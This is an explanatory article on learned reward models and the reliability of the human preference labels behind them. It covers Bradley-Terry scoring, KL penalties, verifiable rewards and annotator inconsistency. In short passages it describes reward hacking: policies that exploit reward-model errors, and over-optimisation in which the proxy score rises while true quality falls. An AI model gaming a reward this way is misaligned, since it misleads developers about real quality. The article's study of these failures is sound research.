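# The reliability of learned reward models and of the human annotations behind them

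## How do human judgments become a reward signal?

A reward model is a neural network that gives numerical scores to an AI system's outputs. Annotators, who are people paid or asked to judge those outputs, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the network learns to score the marked answers above the others. Developers then use the scores either to pick among the system's outputs or to train the system itself. Training the system this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number for each (the reward), and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions or, for a chatbot, to produce answers.

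### Goals that are hard to program

In a game such as Pong, the reward is easy to write down because the game keeps score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks without a score, such as getting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express the goal as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that earns the reward without doing what anyone wanted. Demonstrations help only where a person can perform the task, which is difficult when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. A person also cannot score everything the robot does, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

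They had people judge a small sample of the behaviour and trained a network, the reward model, to predict those judgments for the rest. Three processes ran in parallel. The first ran the policy in a simulator and updated it to raise the predicted reward. The second picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The third refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Annotators needed three to five seconds for an average pair.

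On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training the same algorithm on the game's own score, but in Qbert the policy never got past the first level. The more telling demonstration was a task with no true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 judgments, which the researchers themselves gave in under an hour.

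Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using a program instead of a human annotator. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model, trained only on comparisons of early behaviour, had captured just part of the goal.

OpenAI researchers soon applied the method to text, first in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang,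 Wu and colleagues, 2022) then used the method to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow a wide range of instructions. Annotators preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### From sampled outputs to a fitted score

InstructGPT's training sequence became the standard one. It starts from a language model trained to predict the next word of a large body of text. Ouyang and colleagues first trained this model to imitate answers that annotators had written, using about 13,000 prompts (the requests a user types in). They then sampled several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts and asked a team of about 40 contractors to rank the answers.

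Each annotator ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, but comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping every pair from one prompt in the same training batch prevented the overfitting.

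This step produces preference data, which are records of a prompt, the answer an annotator preferred and the answer the annotator rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The record includes neither the reason for the choice nor a measure of how much better the preferred answer was.

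Recording only which output a person prefers has advantages. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Lambert also points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, that judging is far easier than writing. A person can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either.

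Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The earlier layers turn the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of that list. Training adjusts these weights and usually the rest of the network too.

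### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

Annotators supply choices, while the network has to supply scores. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

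where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work in the same way: the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Developers fit the scores by minimising the average loss over the dataset. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, so it grows as the predictions get worse.

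| Score of preferred answer minus score of rejected answer | Predicted chance of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

A confident mistake therefore raises the loss far more than a confident success lowers it. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the wrong answer. That probability is 0.88 when the gap is 2 in the wrong direction and 0.12 when it is 2 in the right direction. Pairs that the model already orders correctly soon have little effect on training.

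The gap between two answers' scores measures how predictably annotators choose one over the other, not how much better it is. If many annotators judge the same pair and 73% choose answer A, the loss is lowest when A scores about 1 point higher than B. A trivial flaw that everyone notices, such as a misspelt first word, can therefore produce a wider gap than a serious difference that divides annotators.

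The formula also assumes that people's mistakes vanish as the gap between two scores grows, but a tired annotator will sometimes click the wrong button however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. A second assumption is that preferences fit on a single scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by 1, so A and C differ by 2, and the formula requires that people prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer C to A instead, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. Lambert regards the single scale as the weak point of the approach, because preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular, and because one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone and length. Annotators also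 disagree with one another, but the standard loss treats them as one person.

### The free constant in every prompt's scores

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the answers score 3 and 1, the predicted preference for the first is 88%. If they score 103 and 101, the prediction and the loss are the same. Comparisons therefore cannot distinguish between these two reward models, and the scores for each prompt may be shifted by a different constant.

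Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They show that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities and lead to the same best policy under the usual training objective. This difference changes the score of every possible answer to a prompt by the same amount, so it does not change which answers the policy learns to favour.

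Developers usually shift the scores before using them so that zero falls at a convenient point. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their annotators' demonstrations. This shift applies one constant to the whole dataset, so it doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable. If a poem scores 2 and an answer to a question about tax law scores 1, that isn't evidence that the poem is better. Averages over many prompts can safely be used to compare two policies if both answered the same prompts, because any constant specific to a prompt then cancels.

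### Selecting with the score and training on it

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. The policy produces N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, but each final answer requires N drafts.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so that it produces high-scoring answers at the first attempt. Left to itself such training can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text, into regions where the reward model has never seen a comparison. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

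R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.46 points. The penalty has two purposes: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model trained.

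The value of β strongly affects how much the policy responds to differences in score. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1. With β at 1, the better-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so a small and possibly accidental difference in score almost entirely determines which of the two the policy gives. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this solution to derive direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

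Best-of-N also moves the outputs away from the starting policy. For most tasks, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for the best of 16 and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Selection therefore strengthens only slowly as N grows.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

Whichever method the developer chooses, it raises the reward model's score, called the proxy reward. This score stands in for what the developer wants to improve, which is the quality of the answers as people would judge it, called the gold reward. With enough optimisation, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls, a stage that researchers call over-optimisation.

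Measuring the gold reward properly would take fresh human judgments at every stage of training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher. They trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and could check every output against the gold score without new human judgments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

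Such experiments measure the distance between two networks. Gao and colleagues' gold model gives perfectly consistent labels, unlike human annotators, and because it shares its basic architecture with the proxies, its labels may also be less surprising than human ones. The results therefore show how a proxy fails in an easier case than learning from human labels.

### Learned reward models in 2026

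Where a program can check the result, developers now mostly use a verifiable reward instead of a learned reward model. The program computes this reward by, for example, comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), rewards from rules or verifiers have become the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a program returns the same score every time, needs almost no resources to run, and makes the training target unambiguous, whereas a learned model is an approximation whose errors the policy can exploit. The guide recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be made verifiable, so learned reward models are still used there.

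LLM judges are used in the same role as reward models. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades outputs by following written instructions, often a rubric, without having been trained as a reward model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a procedure in which the rubric divides quality into explicit criteria, the judge assesses each one, and a program combines the verdicts into a single number. The reasons for a score can then be inspected, which is hardly true of a reward model's output, but the result depends heavily on how good the judge is.

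*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) argues that single overall scores can be unreliable on tasks without one correct answer. The paper proposes its own rubric method, so it has a stake in the comparison. It also reports that many existing judges assess an answer only by reading it, and that those that compare two answers side by side don't score either one independently, which makes them awkward to use as a reward. In practice, developers combine methods. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) lists several systems that add programmatic checks to a model's judgments, and cites recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as signs that rubrics and programmatic rewards now matter in large-scale training. Some rubrics also draw on preference data, since one common way to write them is to show a language model a preferred and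 a rejected answer and ask which criteria separate the two.

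## How consistent are human annotators?

The Bradley-Terry formula treats preference data as the choices of one annotator who occasionally makes mistakes. Researchers can test this assumption in two ways. To measure inter-annotator agreement, they can give the same pair of answers to several annotators and count how often the choices match. To measure self-consistency, they can show one annotator the same pair again later and check whether the choice stays the same. Annotators can be self-consistent and still disagree with each other. For example, those with firm but opposite political views may disagree on every political question without ever contradicting themselves.

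Agreement and self-consistency both measure reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result a second time. Validity is whether it captures what it is supposed to capture. Labels can be reliable without being valid. If every annotator always picked the longer answer, agreement and self-consistency would both be perfect, but the labels would record length instead of quality. Low consistency still limits how good the labels can be, because a label that might have gone the other way an hour later carries little information about what the annotator values.

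### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand but doesn't correct for chance agreement. Two annotators who choose between two labels by coin toss will agree half the time on average, and chance agreement can be far higher when one label is much more common than the other.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

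κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators each check 100 answers for harmful content, with these results:

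| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| A: harmless | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 92 answers out of 100, but on only one of the nine that at least one of them flagged as harmful. Each calls 95% of the answers harmless, so by chance both would say "harmless" 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and "harmful" 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

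If half the answers had been harmful, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84, so a kappa value is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is. Kappa is easier to interpret for preference comparisons. When the two answers appear in random order, neither is more likely to win because of its position, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one.

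### Agreement rates for preference data

Three early papers on RLHF for language models reported percent agreement: Stiennon and colleagues' paper on summarisation, Ouyang and colleagues' paper on InstructGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), on an assistant that Anthropic trained. The last column of the table converts each rate to kappa, assuming that chance agreement is 50%.

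| Work | Whose judgments | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Annotators and researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Researchers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Annotators who produced the training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Annotators who did not | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues (2022) | Annotators and researchers | about 63% | 0.26 |

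Training annotators better would probably not remove most of this disagreement. The researchers who designed the summarisation task agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues screened the annotators who produced their training data, but a second group who had not taken the screening test agreed with one another slightly more often. Instructions may matter more. Bai and colleagues, who report the lowest agreement, largely let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Agreement also depends on the material being compared, since two drafts from the same model are harder to tell apart than a good answer and a poor one, so the table is not a ranking of annotation teams.

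Newer datasets keep several judgments of each item, which makes disagreement easier to study. MultiPref (2024) has four annotators for every pair of answers, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 (2024) has at least three ratings of each answer on five-point scales. To measure agreement on graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappas are not directly comparable with the percentages above.

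Many developers discard information about how strongly annotators agreed before training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 3-to-2 vote usually becomes the same label as a 5-to-0 vote. Its method instead weights each pair by how strongly the more reliable annotators agree.

Researchers also cannot tell from an agreement rate alone why annotators disagree. Annotators would agree 73% of the time if each independently recognised the better answer 84% of the time, if they always agreed on 46% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, or if 84% of them always held one view on every pair and 16% always held the opposite view. Self-consistency, the rate at which annotators repeat their own judgments, would be 73% in the first two cases and 100% in the third. Researchers therefore need repeated judgments of the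 same items by the same annotators to find out how much disagreement is noise.

### One annotator, two similar items

Repeated judgments are rare in preference data. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for them in two public datasets whose creators had not planned to test consistency.

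For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the annotator rated every answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not display the number. In later turns, the annotator rated two answers from whichever model had scored highest in the first turn.

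The other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings of requests rather than answers. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, ranging from benign to unambiguously harmful. They selected 150 of these prompts, mostly borderline ones, and 100 annotators each rated all 150 for harm on a scale from 0 to 100.

To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. They accepted pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is roughly the standard deviation of a typical annotator's scores.

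| Dataset and analysis | Similar pairs | Rated inconsistently | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, main analysis | about 683 | 19.9% | – |
| PRISM, robustness check | 43,933 | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

For PRISM, the headline figures are an inconsistency rate of 19.9% across pairs and a median rate of 56.4% per annotator, but these cannot both describe the same set of pairs. In the main analysis, only 27% of annotators had any inconsistent pair, so the median annotator's rate was zero. The 56.4% fits the much larger pool in the robustness check, where more than half of all pairs counted as inconsistent.

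That larger pool probably consists mostly of pairs of different answers to the same message. Kirk and colleagues collected an average of about 3.75 answers to each opening message, which makes roughly 42,000 such pairs, close to the 43,933 in the pool. If this explanation is right, an annotator who gave a good answer 80 points and a poor answer 40 was counted as inconsistent, even though the task was to tell the two apart. The 56.4% would then have little to do with unstable judgment. The main analysis has a milder form of the same problem, since the annotator had seen the same answer twice in only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs.

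### The 44 identical repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only cases where the prompt, answer and model were identical. This left 44 pairs. The two scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching 89 points and then 15.

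These cases show that annotators sometimes contradict themselves badly, but not how often. The researchers started from pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points and did not count identical repeats that received similar scores, so they acknowledge that they cannot estimate a base rate.

The time between the two ratings is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues treat them as judgments made on separate occasions. In PRISM's later turns, however, annotators saw two answers from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same short answer twice. In one of the 44 pairs, the annotator wrote "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" and scored two identical replies, which mention tips on investing money, at 100 and 50. It seems unlikely that the annotator typed the same thanks in two separate conversations and received the same reply in both. If the two copies appeared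 together, the annotator may have scored them differently because the interface required two ratings, not because of a change of mind.

### Rewording the request

The PluriHarms analysis tested whether ratings stay the same when a prompt is reworded. It used only seven pairs of prompts, which nearly all of the 100 annotators rated. One of the researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent and four to differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one of the four, a question about gaining children's trust online concerned children under 12 in one version and teenagers in the other.

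This weakens the 35.7% figure considerably. Li and colleagues had deliberately varied how harmful their prompts were, so two prompts on the same subject could deserve very different scores. In about 106 of the 240 ratings counted as inconsistent under the 15-point rule, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered more harmful. High similarity between embeddings shows that two prompts concern the same subject, but not that they ask for the same thing.

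The three equivalent pairs give a better test. Annotators' scores stayed within 15 points 70.8% of the time and differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The results varied greatly between the pairs:

| Subject of the pair | Average scores | Share of annotators differing by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of executives at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
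| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One annotator gave the two reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. The average scores for that pair differed by 15 points, so the annotators as a group found one version more alarming. The wording was "ignoring alarms" in one version and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms" in the other. Either the vivid wording swayed them, or they saw a real difference that the researcher had missed. For the app prompts, 22% of annotators changed their scores sharply, but the averages were nearly the same because the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out, which looks more like instability.

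On the four pairs that were not equivalent, annotators scored the milder prompt more than 15 points above the more harmful one in 7.9% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 new annotators, two of whom (about 13%) gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart.

### Could the annotators simply have been careless?

Carelessness could also explain why annotators disagree. PluriHarms annotators answered 60 questions about themselves and then rated more than 150 prompts, in a session that typically lasted about an hour. Li and colleagues hid three attention checks among the prompts, each asking for a score within a certain range, and excluded the eight people who failed any of them. The remaining annotators also rated six prompts with obvious answers, giving the harmful ones an average of 92 points and the benign ones 6.6.

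Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the 100-point swings, because these same attentive annotators produced them and because inattention should not affect reworded prompts while sparing obvious ones. The attention checks are weaker support for this than they seem. Someone who answers one prompt in ten without reading it still has a 73% chance of passing all three checks. Such a person would give at least one careless rating in 19% of pairs, which is about the same as the 16.7% of pairs with large gaps. These careless ratings would barely change the group averages on the obvious prompts.

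The differences between the equivalent pairs are more persuasive. Random lapses should have affected all three pairs, but the Goldman Sachs prompts produced large gaps for only 5% of annotators. The other 17 to 19 percentage points on the technical prompts need another explanation. Annotators may have had no firm view of how dangerous such requests are, as the researchers argue, or they may have skimmed the technical text, which is still a kind of inattention. Data from a single session can't distinguish between these explanations.

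Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the kind of inconsistency in PRISM depended on the kind of content, which inattention would not explain. This argument is partly circular, because they used the content to help classify each inconsistency.

### Inconsistency and milder harm ratings

Random errors would partly cancel out when developers combine the judgments of many annotators, but Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence that the errors in PluriHarms lean in one direction. They divided the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator. This is the variance of the annotator's scores within a theme divided by the variance of an equal number of their scores drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's scores vary about as much within a theme as they do in general.

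Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all annotators alike gives too much influence to permissive and unstable judgments.

However, the ratio measures something different from the 15-point gap, and a high ratio does not necessarily indicate a contradiction. An annotator who scores every prompt about self-harm near 90 and every prompt about workplaces near 20 has a low ratio, because the scores barely vary within each theme. Another annotator who scores prompts on both subjects anywhere from 10 to 90, depending on how dangerous each request seems, has a ratio close to 1, though these judgments may be stable and arguably more careful. People who reserve high scores for the worst requests will tend to have both a high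 ratio and a low average, which would produce at least some of the correlation.

The researchers also tested how this difference affects group verdicts. They simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five of the real annotators for each prompt, and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. In their detailed results, removing the less consistent half of the annotators flipped the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and removing the more consistent half flipped it on 11. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of verdicts, but that figure appears to be the sum of the two results.

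Even that number is hard to judge, because the researchers didn't repeat the exercise with a random half of the annotators. PluriHarms consists largely of borderline prompts, so any change of panel will flip some verdicts. The experiment also doesn't show which verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether excluding inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

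They also found no easy way to identify inconsistent annotators in advance. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The prompts' theme explained more than four times as much of it as the annotator's identity did.

### Why annotators are inconsistent

At least five causes can make annotators contradict themselves or one another. They leave different traces in the data.

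| Cause | When the same annotator sees the item again | When other annotators see it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Usually the same answer, with occasional lapses | Scattered disagreement |
| No opinion | Close to random | Close to random |
| An opinion formed on the spot | Changes with wording, order and mood | Disagreement, or a shared shift when the wording changes |
| Different readings of the instructions | The same answer | Lasting disagreement |
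| Different values | The same answer | Lasting disagreement |

Annotators can give inconsistent ratings by mistake, for example by misreading an answer, misunderstanding the scale or clicking the wrong button. In one PRISM conversation, the model malfunctioned and merely repeated the annotator's question. The annotator rated this non-answer 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute four of the 44 identical repeats to faults of this kind.

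People asked for a view often give one they don't hold. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when researchers asked them the same policy question at different times. He called such answers non-attitudes. Later survey researchers found that adding a "don't know" option changes the results substantially. Preference annotation encourages the same behaviour, since annotators must usually score a greeting in the same way as an argument about abortion. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 repeats as cases of no opinion, including the greeting rated 10, 50 and 100.

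Annotators may form an opinion on the spot when they have real concerns that bear on an answer but haven't settled how to weigh them. The political scientist John Zaller described people as holding a range of considerations and answering from whichever ones come to mind. The form of the question can therefore change the answer. People react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, and may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. In PRISM, an annotator asked a model whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored its noncommittal reply 87 one time and 54 another; the reply could be read as balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 14 of the repeats to opinions formed on the spot, and the one remaining case, about whether a person who leads an insurrection can be good, to a genuine but unsettled view.

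These counts depend on how the researchers read each case. One question they asked was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they treated a "no" as evidence of a non-attitude. All 18 cases of generic small talk were therefore almost certain to be classified as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently and that a missing opinion can look exactly like a very unstable one.

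Annotators may disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. They could share the same values and still disagree about most answers. Each would be self-consistent, so giving them the same items again would not reveal the problem. Researchers would have to interview annotators about how they understand the criteria or compare rating patterns between groups.

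Even if all annotators read the instructions in the same way and answered with care, some disagreement would remain because they value different things. Before their annotators began conversations with language models, Kirk and colleagues asked them how important various qualities were in a model. The annotators largely agreed on the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which had average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of about 15. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

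Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that differences between annotators are lasting. They used GPT-4.1 to predict individual harm ratings. Its predictions were off by 19 points on average when it was given examples of the annotator's own earlier ratings, and by 25 when it was given ratings averaged over annotators instead. If the differences between annotators were only noise, an annotator's past ratings would not improve the predictions. Part of the improvement may come from learning which end of the scale someone tends to use, rather than what they value.

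Demographic labels are a poor substitute for an annotator's own record. Li and colleagues found that annotators with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, while those who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. Together, the demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Prompt features explained 27%.

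## What do inconsistent labels do to a reward model?

Random labeling errors do less damage to a reward model than systematic ones. With enough data, a model trained on labels with random errors still ranks answers correctly, although it understates the differences in quality between them. When the errors consistently favor one kind of answer, the model learns that bias as if it were a real preference, and more data with the same errors makes the model more confident without correcting the bias.

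### Random flips shrink the score gaps

Suppose that a fraction e of the labels come out reversed, at random and regardless of the pair. If annotators would prefer answer A to answer B with probability s when they make no slips, the label favours A with probability

s′ = (1 − e)s + e(1 − s).

The first term covers judgments that favor A and are labeled correctly, and the second covers judgments that favor B but have reversed labels. The reward model is trained only on the labels, so it learns a score gap of log(s′ / (1 − s′)), which matches s′.

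With a flip rate of 20% and a true gap of 2, s is 0.88 and s′ is 0.73, so the learned gap is 0.99. s′ cannot rise above 0.8 however large the true gap becomes, so the learned gap cannot exceed log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39.

| True gap | Learned gap, 10% flips | Learned gap, 20% flips | Learned gap, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
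| Upper limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

The answers stay in the same order as long as the flip rate is below half, because s′ is then above 50% whenever s is. But large score gaps shrink the most. With 20% flips, a true gap of 4 appears only a third larger than a true gap of 2, so a dangerous answer may score only slightly lower than a clumsy one.

The upper limit applies to a pair fitted on its own. If A is 2 points above B and B is 2 above C, the table gives learned gaps of 0.99 between A and B, 0.99 between B and C, and 1.32 between A and C. No set of scores can reproduce all three, because the first two gaps must add up to the third. When annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit puts A 0.79 above B and 1.58 above C. The order is still right, but the gap between A and C is far below the true gap of 4.

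Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so this shrinkage does not affect it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the size of the gaps. With β at 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by 7.4, while a gap of 0.99 multiplies them by only 2.7. A developer could lower β to compensate, but the gaps shrink unevenly, so no single β restores them all.

Flips also make each label less informative. If flips happen at rate e, a label comparing two answers of nearly equal quality carries (1 − 2e)² times as much information about the gap in quality as it would without flips. To get the same information, developers would need about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 6 times as many at 30%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

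Most datasets have only one label per pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating a single pair's preference probability to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes up to 97 labels. Reward models can be trained with one label per pair because they pool evidence from similar pairs. This works only if the network learns what those pairs have in common instead of memorising each label.

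Some developers account for flipped labels in the loss. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes a version for direct preference optimisation that gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite label a weight of ε. This is equivalent to assuming that annotators choose the preferred answer with probability 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2, the target gap between the two answers' scores is 1.39 for every pair, so the loss prevents extreme scores but does not undo the shrinkage of the gaps. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers can undo it, because it adds the errors to the model's prediction, so the underlying scores can keep their full gaps.

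### Errors that lean one way

Suppose a short answer should score 1 point more than a long one, but annotators' preference for length adds 1.5 points to the long one. They will choose the long answer 62% of the time, and the reward model will learn to score it 0.5 points higher. More labels from the same annotators make this estimate more precise but don't correct the error. Majority voting makes the error worse, since a panel of five would choose the long answer 72% of the time.

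Flip rates can also vary between pairs. An overall rate of 20% could mean 15% on nine-tenths of the pairs and 65% on the rest, perhaps because the rest contain subtle factual errors that most annotators miss. The reward model would then learn the wrong order for those pairs, and the overall rate would not reveal this.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that preference data typically has this kind of uneven noise, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. They ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a model's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 4% in HelpSteer, 6% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset from Bai and colleagues) and 48% in SHP, which consists of Reddit answers.

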